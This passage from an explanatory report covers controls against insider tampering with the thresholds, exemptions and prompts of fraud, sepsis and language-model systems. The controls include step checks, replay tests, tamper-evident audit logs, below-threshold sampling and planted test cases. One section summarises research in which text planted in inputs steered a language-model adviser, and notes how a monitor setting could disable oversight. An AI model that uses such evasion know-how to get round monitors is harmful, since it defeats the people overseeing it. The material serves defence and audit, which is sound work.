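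Those results are for an attacker who gets one attempt. A persistent attacker who moved the predictions a little at a time could cause false alarms in 63.8% of healthy cases, because the monitor added each prediction it accepted to the history it used to check the next. The manager's five steps work the same way. When Arunkumar and colleagues updated the reference only at inspections every 25 cycles, the figure fell to 48.0%. With inspections every 50 cycles it was 65.5%, slightly worse than with no inspections, because the old reference no longer matched the engine's condition. A bank faces the same tradeoff, since frequent reviews of the baseline give a manager more chances to move it, while infrequent reviews leave it out of date.

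The analogy is limited because no physical law prevents an operator from raising a fraud threshold. Arunkumar and colleagues also explain that their method does not work for a model that outputs a probability, since no value between 0 and 1 is physically impossible. Many recommendation systems, including those that screen payments, produce scores of this kind.

ConfGuard's second check compares the adviser's decision on urgency with the one a fixed rule would make from the same prediction. In a test with an open 14-billion-parameter language model, planted text changed the urgency in 29% of cases without the check, and the check stopped this. But it did almost nothing to stop planted text from changing a part number, a technician or an appointment, because it does not cover those fields. A bank that validates its threshold but not its alert routing would leave a similar gap.

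Step and baseline checks also miss a bad value that nobody changes. By 2016, HSBC had left more than three-quarters of its thresholds unmodified since 2012 or earlier, and all of those unmodified thresholds would have passed these checks.

### Replay tests

A replay test measures what a change would do before it takes effect. The bank runs the proposed threshold on stored payments and compares the resulting alerts with those under the approved baseline. For a move from 2.0 to 2.5, the test would show the approver a loss of 1,742 alerts a day, 96 of them on bad payments. The comparison has to use the baseline because, if the manager has already raised the threshold to 2.4, comparing 2.5 with the current threshold shows a loss of only 216 alerts, 18 of them on bad payments.

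HSBC did something similar before introducing its 2016 scenarios, testing them against just over 17,000 suspicious activity reports from the previous year. The scenarios would have covered 88% of the reports, but once the bank had set the thresholds, they would have identified only about 10%. HSBC introduced them anyway, with six extra rules to improve coverage. Four of those rules contributed to a large backlog of alerts, and the bank paused them in March 2018. A replay can reveal a serious problem, but the bank also needs a rule that blocks the change until someone has dealt with the problem.

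A large fall in alerts is not always bad. When HSBC eventually retuned its thresholds, it estimated that the monthly average would fall from 319,127 alerts to 164,736. Yet about 13% of the retail and commercial customers who triggered alerts under the new thresholds would not have done so under the old ones. The new thresholds probably worked better, although HSBC could not be sure what they missed because it had not sampled the transactions that raised no alert. A validation rule that rejected any change cutting alerts by a third or more would have blocked the new thresholds.

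Replay's main weakness is that it depends on knowing which past cases were bad. The bank in the invented example knows the true status of every payment, but a real bank investigates few of the payments that raise no alert, and its investigators sometimes misjudge the ones that do. *AMLgentex* (2025), which simulates money laundering for researchers, describes how investigators may report a transaction out of caution or close a case they should have pursued. The authorities give banks little feedback that would correct these mistakes.

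Missing labels can reverse the result of a replay. In another simulation, *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), only 14.5% of criminal payments receive a confirmed label, and those designed to evade detection receive one about half as often as the rest. If the invented bank had confirmed the same share of its 96 bad payments, the replay would show 14. With costs of $10 and $270, the change would appear to save about $13,500 a day, when it actually loses about $9,400. The replay would show a loss only if the bank had confirmed at least 63 of the 96. The 14.5% covers all criminal payments, including those that raised no alert, so a real bank would probably confirm a larger share of the bad payments its staff had reviewed.

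Replay is also better at testing a higher threshold than a lower one. Payments that score between 2.0 and 2.5 raise alerts at the old threshold of 2.0, so staff have reviewed them. Suppose the manager succeeds and the threshold stays at 2.5 for a year. If the bank learns about bad payments only from its alerts, replaying that year's payments at 2.0 would show 1,742 extra alerts a day and no known bad payments among them, because staff never reviewed those payments. The bank would then have no evidence from the replay for reversing the harmful change. This is less of a problem for card fraud than for money laundering, because card fraud victims notice missing money and complain, while customers have no reason to report laundering.

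Blocked payments create a different gap, because nobody finds out whether they would have been fraudulent. *SR-Fraud* (2026), a framework in which a language-model agent revises fraud rules and tests them by replay, uses stand-in labels for these payments. The detection rate was 12.3 percentage points higher than a fixed model's with the stand-in labels, and 15.0 points higher with the true labels. Both sets of labels led to the release of the same family of blocked payments, although the band released was slightly broader with the stand-ins. That supports using stand-in labels to decide about a whole category of payments, but they do not show whether any individual payment was fraudulent.

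### Exemptions and expiry dates

An expiry date makes an exemption lapse unless someone renews it. HSBC's suppression rules had none, and the bank did not fully follow its own policy of reviewing them every year. In 2011, it discovered that one rule had been suppressing every alert on retail accounts in Wales. Reviewing the 89,000 wrongly suppressed alerts led to 1,780 suspicious activity reports. Nobody could establish why the rule existed. When HSBC reviewed its other suppression rules in 2013, staff had to reconstruct the logic from the rules themselves and often could not find a business reason for them.

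If each rule had an expiry date, the Welsh rule would have lapsed once nobody could justify it. The dates need to be staggered. By 2015, the rules were suppressing 67% of the alerts HSBC's system generated in the UK, so if they had all expired on the same day, the number of alerts reaching staff would have tripled. Staff facing hundreds of renewals at once may also approve them all without checking.

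Even with an expiry date, a narrow exemption can pass every check. Suppose a dishonest analyst and team lead at the invented bank exempt a fraudster's account for 30 days. The account number is valid and the customer has a low risk rating, so the exemption passes the type and consistency checks. Adding one account to a list of several thousand is the smallest possible step and hardly changes the distance from the baseline. If the fraudster has so far used the account only for ordinary purchases, a replay shows no lost alerts. At ten a day, the fraudster could then make 300 fraudulent payments before the exemption expires.

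These checks fail because the harm depends on what the fraudster does with the account afterwards. The bank can still limit the damage by restricting what an exemption covers, for example to payments under $200 to recipients the customer has paid before. An honest customer would lose little, but a fraudster could no longer use the exemption to send large sums to a new accomplice.

### New York's rules on testing and changes

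New York State requires banks to test and control these settings but leaves the details to them. The requirement is in Part 504 of the state's banking rules, the New York Department of Financial Services' *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications*, which has applied since January 2017. It covers state-chartered banks, New York branches of foreign banks, cheque cashers and money transmitters, but not national banks such as U.S. Bank.

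The current text of Part 504, which the legal publisher Justia reproduces, requires these institutions to test their transaction monitoring before and after putting it into use. Where relevant, the tests must cover the logic of the detection scenarios, the model, the incoming data and the output. Institutions must document their thresholds and the assumptions behind them, and keep analysing whether both are still relevant. They also need policies to ensure that changes to the programme are "defined, managed, controlled, reported, and audited". Part 504 does not prescribe ranges, step limits or replay tests.

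The New York Department of Financial Services went further in its first draft, which would have banned any change an institution made to avoid filing suspicious activity reports or because it lacked the resources to review its alerts. That describes U.S. Bank's alert caps almost exactly. The final version instead required institutions to document any part of the programme that needed material improvement and their plans for improving it.

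The ban would have been hard to enforce because it depended on the motive for a change, and it might have discouraged honest retuning like HSBC's. Without the ban, the regulator has to rely on more general requirements. The regulator could argue that a threshold chosen to suit the number of staff is not "designed to detect" money laundering, or that the institution has broken its duty to fund the programme properly.

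### Who sets the limits?

The checks have settings of their own, such as the range, the largest permitted step and the length of an exemption. A manager who can edit these settings can widen the range to 4.0 and then raise the threshold to 3.5. MITRE's detection rule likewise has fields that each plant must fill in, including the safe range, the approved sources and how much drift counts as significant. An intruder who can add a computer to the list of approved sources can send commands from it without triggering the source check.

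Arunkumar and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot change the monitor's code, its limits or the data used to calibrate it. They say a monitor the attacker can reach "protects nothing", and advise operators to keep the monitor's configuration on a control system separate from the AI agent. This is good advice, but the assumption excludes attacks through operator settings, so their results do not show how well ConfGuard would withstand such an attack.

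One of their findings suggests that such an attack might be easy. ConfGuard's operator chooses what share of untampered cases the monitor may refer to a person. A target of 5% requires calibration records from at least 19 engines, and a target of 1% requires at least 99. The researchers had 50 for each calibration, so at 1% the monitor never referred a case. An operator who changed the target from 5% to 1%, apparently to save staff time, would have switched off the monitor's protection completely, and a range check that accepted any value from 1% to 10% would have allowed the change.

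The supplier knows the model best and could set the outer limits, but it has to allow for differences between sites. A range wide enough for all four health systems that used Epic's sepsis model would let the University of Michigan raise its threshold from 14 to 37. Each site therefore needs its own narrower limits, which should be set by people other than those who propose changes to the threshold.

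Strict control of the limits causes little inconvenience because they rarely need to change. The invented bank could require approval from outside the fraud department for a wider limit, then wait a week before applying it, so nobody could widen the range and raise the threshold on the same night. This would hinder a dishonest manager acting alone, but not executives like those at U.S. Bank, who could approve the wider limits themselves.

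## What can audit logs and monitoring of outcomes reveal?

Executives who can approve their own limits can get past any check that runs before a setting is changed. They may still leave evidence for an auditor or regulator in the audit log (the record of who changed which setting) or in the recommendations the system makes afterward.

### What a log entry should hold

Suppose the team lead at the invented bank proposes raising the threshold from 2.0 to 2.5, the risk officer approves it, and the supplier's engineer enters the new value. A useful log entry would contain roughly the following.

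| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Setting | Fraud threshold |
| Old and new value | 2.0, 2.5 |
| Approved baseline | 2.0 |
| Time | 3 March, 10:42 |
| People | Proposer, approver and engineer, each under their own login |
| Route | Control panel, through the supplier's support connection |
| Reason | "Two reviewers on leave until April" |
| Result of the replay test | 1,742 fewer alerts a day, 96 of them on bad payments |

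Staff can use the old value to reverse the change. People enter the reason and the replay result before anyone knows how the change will turn out, so if fraud losses rise in April, the risk officer can't claim that nobody mentioned the 96 bad payments. An auditor can also ask why the threshold is still 2.5 when the reviewers are back. With a log like this, HSBC's staff could have looked up the purpose of their old suppression rules instead of having to guess it.

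If the changed setting is a system prompt, the audit log entry needs to include the full old and new text and the model version. If an AI agent made the change, the entry also needs to include the email or document that prompted the agent.

The bank should also log rejected proposals and lookups. A manager who tries 2.9, 2.7 and 2.6 before the software accepts 2.5 may be trying to find the limit. A clerk who reads the threshold and passes it to a fraudster changes no settings, so the record of the lookup may be the only trace.

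ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on logging, suggests that each log entry include the time, source, event type, data and severity level. The draft has no separate fields for an old value, a reason or an approver, so the bank would have to include those in the data.

### Protecting the log from the people it records

At U.S. Bank, an employee kept staffing limits out of a meeting's minutes, and the chief compliance officer deleted the alert caps from a presentation. A log offers little protection if the people whose actions it records can edit it. One remedy is append-only storage, where new entries can be added but old ones can't be changed or deleted until a set date. Whoever administers the storage may still be able to bypass this restriction, so the bank also needs a way to detect tampering.

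A hash chain can help show whether an audit log has been altered. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, and changing one character gives a completely different code. With a good hash function, there is no publicly known practical way to write a second text that matches the code of the first.

1. The software writes the first entry and computes its hash.
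2. It copies that hash into the second entry, then computes the hash of the whole second entry.
3. It does the same for every later entry, so the latest hash depends on everything before it.
4. Every hour, it sends the latest hash to someone outside the bank's fraud and IT departments, such as an external auditor.
5. To check the log, the auditor recomputes all the hashes from the first entry onwards and compares them with the copies.

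Suppose the log has 100 entries and a dishonest administrator changes "2.5" to "2.1" in entry 40. The new hash of entry 40 no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. The administrator can hide this mismatch by recomputing the hashes of entries 40 to 100, but then the hash of entry 100 differs from the auditor's copy. The auditor's copies of hashes from before entry 40 still match, so the auditor knows roughly where the tampering begins.

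The fourth step is essential because, without an outside copy, the administrator could rewrite the whole chain undetected. Even with hourly copies, someone could rewrite the entries made since the last copy. The chain also can't restore the original text, so the bank needs a second copy of the log itself.

A hash chain also cannot reveal a change that was never logged. If someone edits the threshold directly in the database, the chain remains intact. The bank can catch this by comparing the live settings with the log every few minutes. If the live threshold is 2.5 and the latest log entry is 2.0, someone has changed it through a route that bypasses logging.

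The ISO/IEC draft includes checks that log data is accurate, complete and free of tampering. It also requires suppliers to document what the system does when the log runs out of memory. If the software drops new entries when the log is full, an intruder could flood it with trivial events to keep later actions from being recorded.

### Why an authorised change looks normal

A log can be complete and accurate without showing that a change was harmful. The entry in the table would look the same if the team lead had invented the staff shortage to help an accomplice.

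Automated monitoring of logs has the same weakness, partly by design. MITRE's *Detection of Modify Alarm Settings* (2025, last revised October 2026) gives four rules for spotting tampering with industrial alarms. They cover commands sent over the network, edits to configuration files, direct writes to a controller's memory, and changes made on a control-room computer by the wrong program. All four raise an alert only if the change does not come from someone authorised to make it and either falls outside an approved maintenance period or lacks a matching change request. MITRE also tells plants to suppress alerts for activity that fully matches an approved procedure.

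Like MITRE's rules for changed parameters, these rules would miss a dishonest insider. At the bank, they would not flag even a threshold change made at 3 a.m. with no change request, if the team lead who made it was authorized to do so.

Such rules are lenient because dishonest exemptions are rare. If the bank's analysts make 100 exemptions a day and one a month is dishonest, a rule that flagged every exemption would produce about 3,000 alerts for each dishonest exemption, and staff would soon stop reading them.

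Patterns across many entries can reveal more than any single entry. An auditor might look for a proposer who nearly always gets the same approver, or for a long run of changes in one direction. If honest retuning were equally likely to raise or lower a threshold, ten changes in a row would all go in the same direction once in 512 times. TD Bank's executives, who approved only threshold changes that left false alarms unchanged or reduced them, would have stood out on this test. Honest changes may also run in one direction, for example while a bank corrects thresholds that were far too low, so a long run is a reason to ask questions.

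Logs also contain little evidence of how carefully someone reviewed a change before approving it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors miss many failures in work that people and AI share, including failures of delegation and oversight. The bank could record when the approver opened the replay result and when they gave approval. If a risk officer approved 40 requests in ten minutes, an average of 15 seconds each is too little to assess the changes independently.

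### The disputed incident at Oldsmar

A possible attack on a water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, shows how much can remain uncertain when records cannot identify who made a change. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office (2021) said in *Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant* that an unknown suspect remotely entered the plant's computer system at 8:00 a.m. and 1:30 p.m. on 5 February 2021. The first visit raised no concern because supervisors often logged in remotely. During the second, a plant operator watched someone raise the level of sodium hydroxide (lye), a caustic chemical used to control the water's acidity. The operator reversed the change at once, and nobody was harmed.

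CyberScoop's 2023 article *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* reported that the level had gone from 100 parts per million to 11,000, but that there might have been no intruder. The FBI told CyberScoop that it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion. Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's former city manager, called the incident a "non-event" and said that the employee praised for catching the change had probably caused it by "banging on his keyboard".

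WaterISAC, which shares security information among US water utilities, had suggested early on that an authorised person might have made a typing error. Someone who wanted to change 100 to 110 could type "110" over the first digit, forget to delete the two remaining zeros, and end up with 11,000.

None of these accounts is proven. The FBI's own statement was weaker than Braithwaite's second-hand account of its conclusions, since failing to confirm an intrusion does not rule one out. CISA's official advisory, *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility*, attributes the change to "unidentified cyber actors" who gained unauthorised access, but later in the same paragraph reports that the FBI could not confirm a targeted intrusion. In 2023, the sheriff's office said its case was still open.

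Better records could narrow down the cause of the change. A log of remote connections, stored away from the plant's computers, would show whether anyone was connected at 1:30 p.m. and from which network address. If nobody was, the change came from inside the plant. A log of each value as the person typed it might distinguish a deliberate entry of 11,000 from a mistyped 110.

Individual logins would help too, but the plant's users all shared one password for remote access, according to a Massachusetts government advisory that Fortune (2021) reported. A log would therefore have shown the same credentials for a supervisor, a former employee or a stranger. Even individual passwords alone would not have proved who logged in. CyberScoop's *Investigators suggest hackers exploited weak password security to breach Florida water facility* found that a collection of leaked passwords that appeared online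 days earlier included some belonging to city employees.

Investigators may hold records they have not published, and no log could prove what the person intended. Oldsmar also involved no AI or recommendation. The setting directly controlled a chemical dose, and an employee happened to see it change on screen. A bank employee reviewing incoming alerts would see no such change when someone raises a threshold.

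### The logging rules in December 2026

European standards and law come close to requiring a log of setting changes, but none of the current rules clearly requires the entry described above.

The most specific guidance is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), from the European standards body ETSI. It recommends, but does not require, that developers keep an audit log of changes to system prompts and other configuration that affects how a system works. It does require them to keep an audit trail for the models, datasets and prompts in a system, but this requirement does not mention other configuration, such as thresholds.

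ETSI places a general duty on operators to log "system and user actions". This presumably covers an employee raising a threshold, although ETSI does not specify that the log must include the old value, the reason or the approver. ETSI also recommends, but does not require, that operators analyse their logs and monitor performance for sudden or gradual changes. It does require developers and operators to consider the security risks whenever they introduce or update a setting. ETSI's definition of a developer includes anyone who adapts an AI system, so a clinic that writes its own system prompt might count as one.

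The EU AI Act's *Article 12* will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This requirement was due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026. An amending law, which entered into force on 27 July according to the National Law Review, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The invented bank may be exempt, because the Act's credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

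It is unclear whether Article 12 requires logs to record changes to operator settings. Logs must help identify risks and "substantial modifications", which the Act defines partly as changes that the supplier's original assessment did not foresee. If the supplier allowed for any threshold from 1.0 to 3.0, a change to 2.5 was foreseen and would not be a substantial modification. It might still count as relevant to risk or to the operator's duty to monitor the system.

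The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, which includes face searches like those of the UK police. The log must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. The list omits the similarity threshold, although it largely determines how many innocent people the software suggests as matches.

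Operators must keep logs for at least six months, according to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's summary of the Act. The misuse in the bank cases went on for longer than that. U.S. Bank's alert caps, for example, lasted at least five years. A manager who raises the threshold by 0.1 every three months takes a year to get from 2.0 to 2.5, and by then the bank could have deleted the log entries for the first increases.

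Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details, and a company that follows an officially recognised one is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025), the EU had published only one such standard for high-risk systems as of October 2026, on quality management. The late standards were one reason for postponing the deadlines.

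CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1) is a European draft that went out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for May 2027. It requires logs that let an authority or the supplier reconstruct how the system was working well enough to verify that it stayed within its intended purpose. A log that omits the threshold for flagging payments would arguably fail this test, since nobody could reconstruct why the system did not flag a given payment. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the draft also requires the logs to be kept until people can identify the harm and attribute it to its source, which could take much longer than six months.

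The other draft, the international standard ISO/IEC 24970, describes logging in general, and the European draft builds on it. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final-draft stage by June 2026, but neither standard was finished. The 2025 version of the ISO/IEC draft has headings for events that should trigger a log entry, including software errors, suspected attacks, changes in a model's behaviour and human oversight, but it has no heading for a change of settings.

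### Watching the number of alerts

An authorised change can look normal in the log, so the bank also needs to watch what the system does afterwards. The simplest measure is the daily number of alerts. If the number of payments were the same every day, the number of alerts would vary only by chance, with a standard deviation of about 48, and even small changes to the threshold would be obvious. But the number of payments varies too. The last column below assumes that its standard deviation is 15% of its average, which is equivalent to about 377 alerts.

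| Change | Alerts lost per day | Standard deviations, chance only | Standard deviations, volume varies by 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 2.0 to 2.5 | 1,742 | 36 | 4.6 |
| Threshold 2.0 to 2.1 | 506 | 10 | 1.3 |
| One fraudster's account exempted | 5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The jump to 2.5 stands out either way, but the move to 2.1 does not, because about one day in ten is quiet enough to produce a fall of that size anyway. A manager who raises the threshold in small steps can therefore stay within normal variation each time.

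The bank can remove much of this variation by dividing alerts by payments. The share of payments that raise an alert falls from 2.5% to 2.0% when the threshold moves to 2.1, however busy the day. Some variation unrelated to the threshold remains, for instance when customers make unusual purchases before a holiday and more of them score highly. Averaging over time also reduces the variation. If daily volumes vary independently, the weekly average has a standard deviation of about 6%, and a lasting fall of 20% is more than three times that. The bank should compare each average with a fixed period before the first change, since a rolling average would fall with each change the manager made.

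If the bank caps alerts, the number of alerts reveals almost nothing, because a system that always sends its 2,514 highest-scoring payments will send that many whether fraud is rare or common. The bank should instead watch the lowest score that still raises an alert, which shows the effective threshold.

A sudden improvement also deserves investigation. When the threshold rises to 2.5, the share of alerts that are correct doubles from 10% to 20%. A change in criminal behavior or a better model might explain a small improvement, but a doubling overnight, with no new model, probably means someone has changed a setting.

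If the bank stores every score, an auditor can check the alerts exactly. The auditor counts the payments that scored above the approved threshold of 2.0, leaves out accounts with an approved exemption, and compares the total with the number of alerts. The two numbers should be identical. If someone raised the threshold to 2.1 without approval, about 506 payments a day would have no matching alert, and ordinary variation could not explain any of them. The check would also expose a single unapproved exemption, which the daily totals would not reveal.

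The exact check fails if the risk officer formally approved the higher threshold, because the auditor would then use the new value. It also fails if the supplier quietly subtracts 0.5 from every score, because that changes both totals equally. However, the auditor could detect the subtraction by tracking the average score. The average of 100,000 scores varies by chance by only about 0.003 from day to day, so a fall of 0.5 would be unmistakable.

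### Below-threshold testing

Counting alerts can show that a setting has changed, but not whether the change did harm. To learn that, the bank has to look at some of the payments its system did not flag. In below-threshold testing, staff review a sample of cases that scored just under the threshold, as U.S. Bank's investigators did.

Suppose the threshold is now 2.5. Of the 1,742 payments a day that score between 2.0 and 2.5, 96 are bad, or 5.5%. If p is the share of bad payments and staff review n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one bad payment is:

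chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.055 and n = 100, this is more than 99%. A sample drawn from all payments without alerts does much worse, because most of them have very low scores and are almost certainly harmless.

| Sample | Share bad | Bad payments expected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 payments scoring 2.0 to 2.5 | 5.5% | 5.5 | Over 99% |
| 300 from everything under 2.5 | 0.35% | 1.0 | 65% |
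| 300 from everything under 2.0 (the original threshold) | 0.26% | 0.8 | 54% |

The two samples of 300 give nearly the same result, so staff could hardly distinguish the harmful threshold from the approved one with this kind of sampling. They would need to review about 12,000 payments to separate the results by two standard deviations. At ten minutes each, that would take 2,000 hours, compared with 17 hours for the 100 payments near the threshold.

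One bad payment just under the threshold doesn't prove anything is wrong. Even at the approved threshold of 2.0, about 2.1% of payments scoring between 1.5 and 2.0 are bad, so a sample of 100 would contain at least one 88% of the time. The bank has to compare the share of bad payments with the share at which a review is worth its cost, which is 3.6% at the bank's true error costs. The share just under 2.0 is lower than that, so the bank is right not to review those payments, but the share just under 2.5 is higher, so a threshold of 2.5 is too high.

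Distinguishing 5.5% from 3.6% takes more than 100 reviews, because a sample of 100 will often contain four or five bad payments in either case. About 370 reviews, or 62 hours of work, would separate the two figures by two standard deviations. The bank could review 100 payments a month for a few months and combine the results. The comparison also depends on honest cost figures, which someone outside the fraud department should supply.

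These reviews also supply known bad payments, which a replay test would otherwise lack after a year with the threshold at 2.5. Monthly samples of 100 payments would have found about 66 bad ones over that year, enough evidence to justify lowering the threshold again.

How the bank organises the tests matters as much as their size. An internal auditor should draw the sample from the stored scores, because a manager who picked the cases could pick harmless ones. If staff receive the sampled payments mixed in with ordinary alerts, they can't tell which ones the system dismissed, so they can't dismiss them for that reason. Managers should also not be able to withhold the results from the board and the regulator, or to cancel the tests. U.S. Bank cancelled its own tests when they kept finding transactions it should have reported.

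In some fields, a reviewer can't easily tell whether an unflagged case was bad. A doctor can check a patient's later records for sepsis, but an investigator reviewing a bank transfer can say only that it looks suspicious, and may be wrong. Below-threshold testing for money laundering therefore measures what investigators would have reported, which is still the right measure of whether a bank is meeting its duty to report.

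### Planted test cases

A planted test case is an invented case whose correct treatment the testers know in advance. At the bank, an auditor could use the bank's own accounts to make two payments, one designed to score 1.95 and the other 2.05. With the threshold at 2.0, only the second payment should raise an alert. If neither does, someone may have raised the threshold, and if both do, someone may have lowered it.

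This test can expose a move to 2.1 on the day it happens, even though the daily number of alerts would still look normal. Planted cases also test the steps between the alert and the decision. If the system raises the alert but no reviewer receives it, someone may have changed the routing. If a reviewer receives it and approves an obviously fraudulent payment, the problem is in the review.

The people who can change the settings must not know which cases are planted. Otherwise, they could add a rule that treats only the auditor's accounts correctly. The auditor should therefore vary the accounts, amounts and times. The auditor must also recheck the expected scores after each model update, because a payment that used to score 2.05 may now score 1.9.

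Planted cases take up reviewers' time, and in a hospital they could be dangerous, because a false sepsis alert for an invented patient might draw a nurse away from a real patient. The hospital could run the planted cases on a copy of the system that reads the live settings, though this would not show whether real alerts reach the ward.

Choosing test cases is harder for a system based on a language model. The clinic's altered prompt stops the system from marking chest pain as urgent if the patient has reported it before. The system would still handle an invented patient with new chest pain correctly, so only a test with repeated chest pain would expose the edit. Testers therefore need cases that cover the exceptions someone might add, and they need to repeat each case because the model's answers vary. If the system mishandles a message half the time, a single test has a 50% chance of missing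 the problem, but five tests have only about a 3% chance.

### Reviewing the exemption list

If a fraudster's account is on the exemption list, below-threshold testing and planted cases will both miss it. The fraudster's payments may score well above the threshold, which would keep them out of a sample from below it, and an auditor's invented payment comes from a different account. The exact count of scores and alerts will also miss the fraudster if an analyst and a team lead followed the proper procedure for the exemption, because the count leaves out approved exemptions.

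To find such an account, the bank has to keep scoring exempt payments and record the alerts they would have raised. Suppose the fraudster makes ten bad payments a day for 30 days, and about half of them score above 2.0. The account would have about 150 suppressed alerts, compared with about seven for an ordinary account with 300 harmless payments. An auditor who ranks exempt accounts by suppressed alerts would find the fraudster near the top.

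Honest customers may also appear at the top of the list, because accounts are usually exempted for repeatedly raising false alarms. A charity that sends money to many countries, for example, could look much like a fraudster. So the auditor has to investigate the top accounts, phone some of the customers, and ask a different analyst to judge whether each exemption still makes sense.

Picking exemptions at random is less effective because a random sample of 50 from a list of 3,000 has only a 1.7% chance of including any particular account. But random checks can reach accounts with few suppressed alerts, which the ranking would leave at the bottom. Staff who make exemptions also can't predict which ones the auditor will examine.

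An auditor could use the log to narrow the search further, giving priority to exemptions that lack a specific reason, that the same two people proposed and approved, or that staff renewed several times. A monthly check would come too late to stop a fraudster who uses a new exemption for one large payment on its first day. To stop that, the bank would need an immediate review whenever an exempt account makes a payment far larger than any before it.
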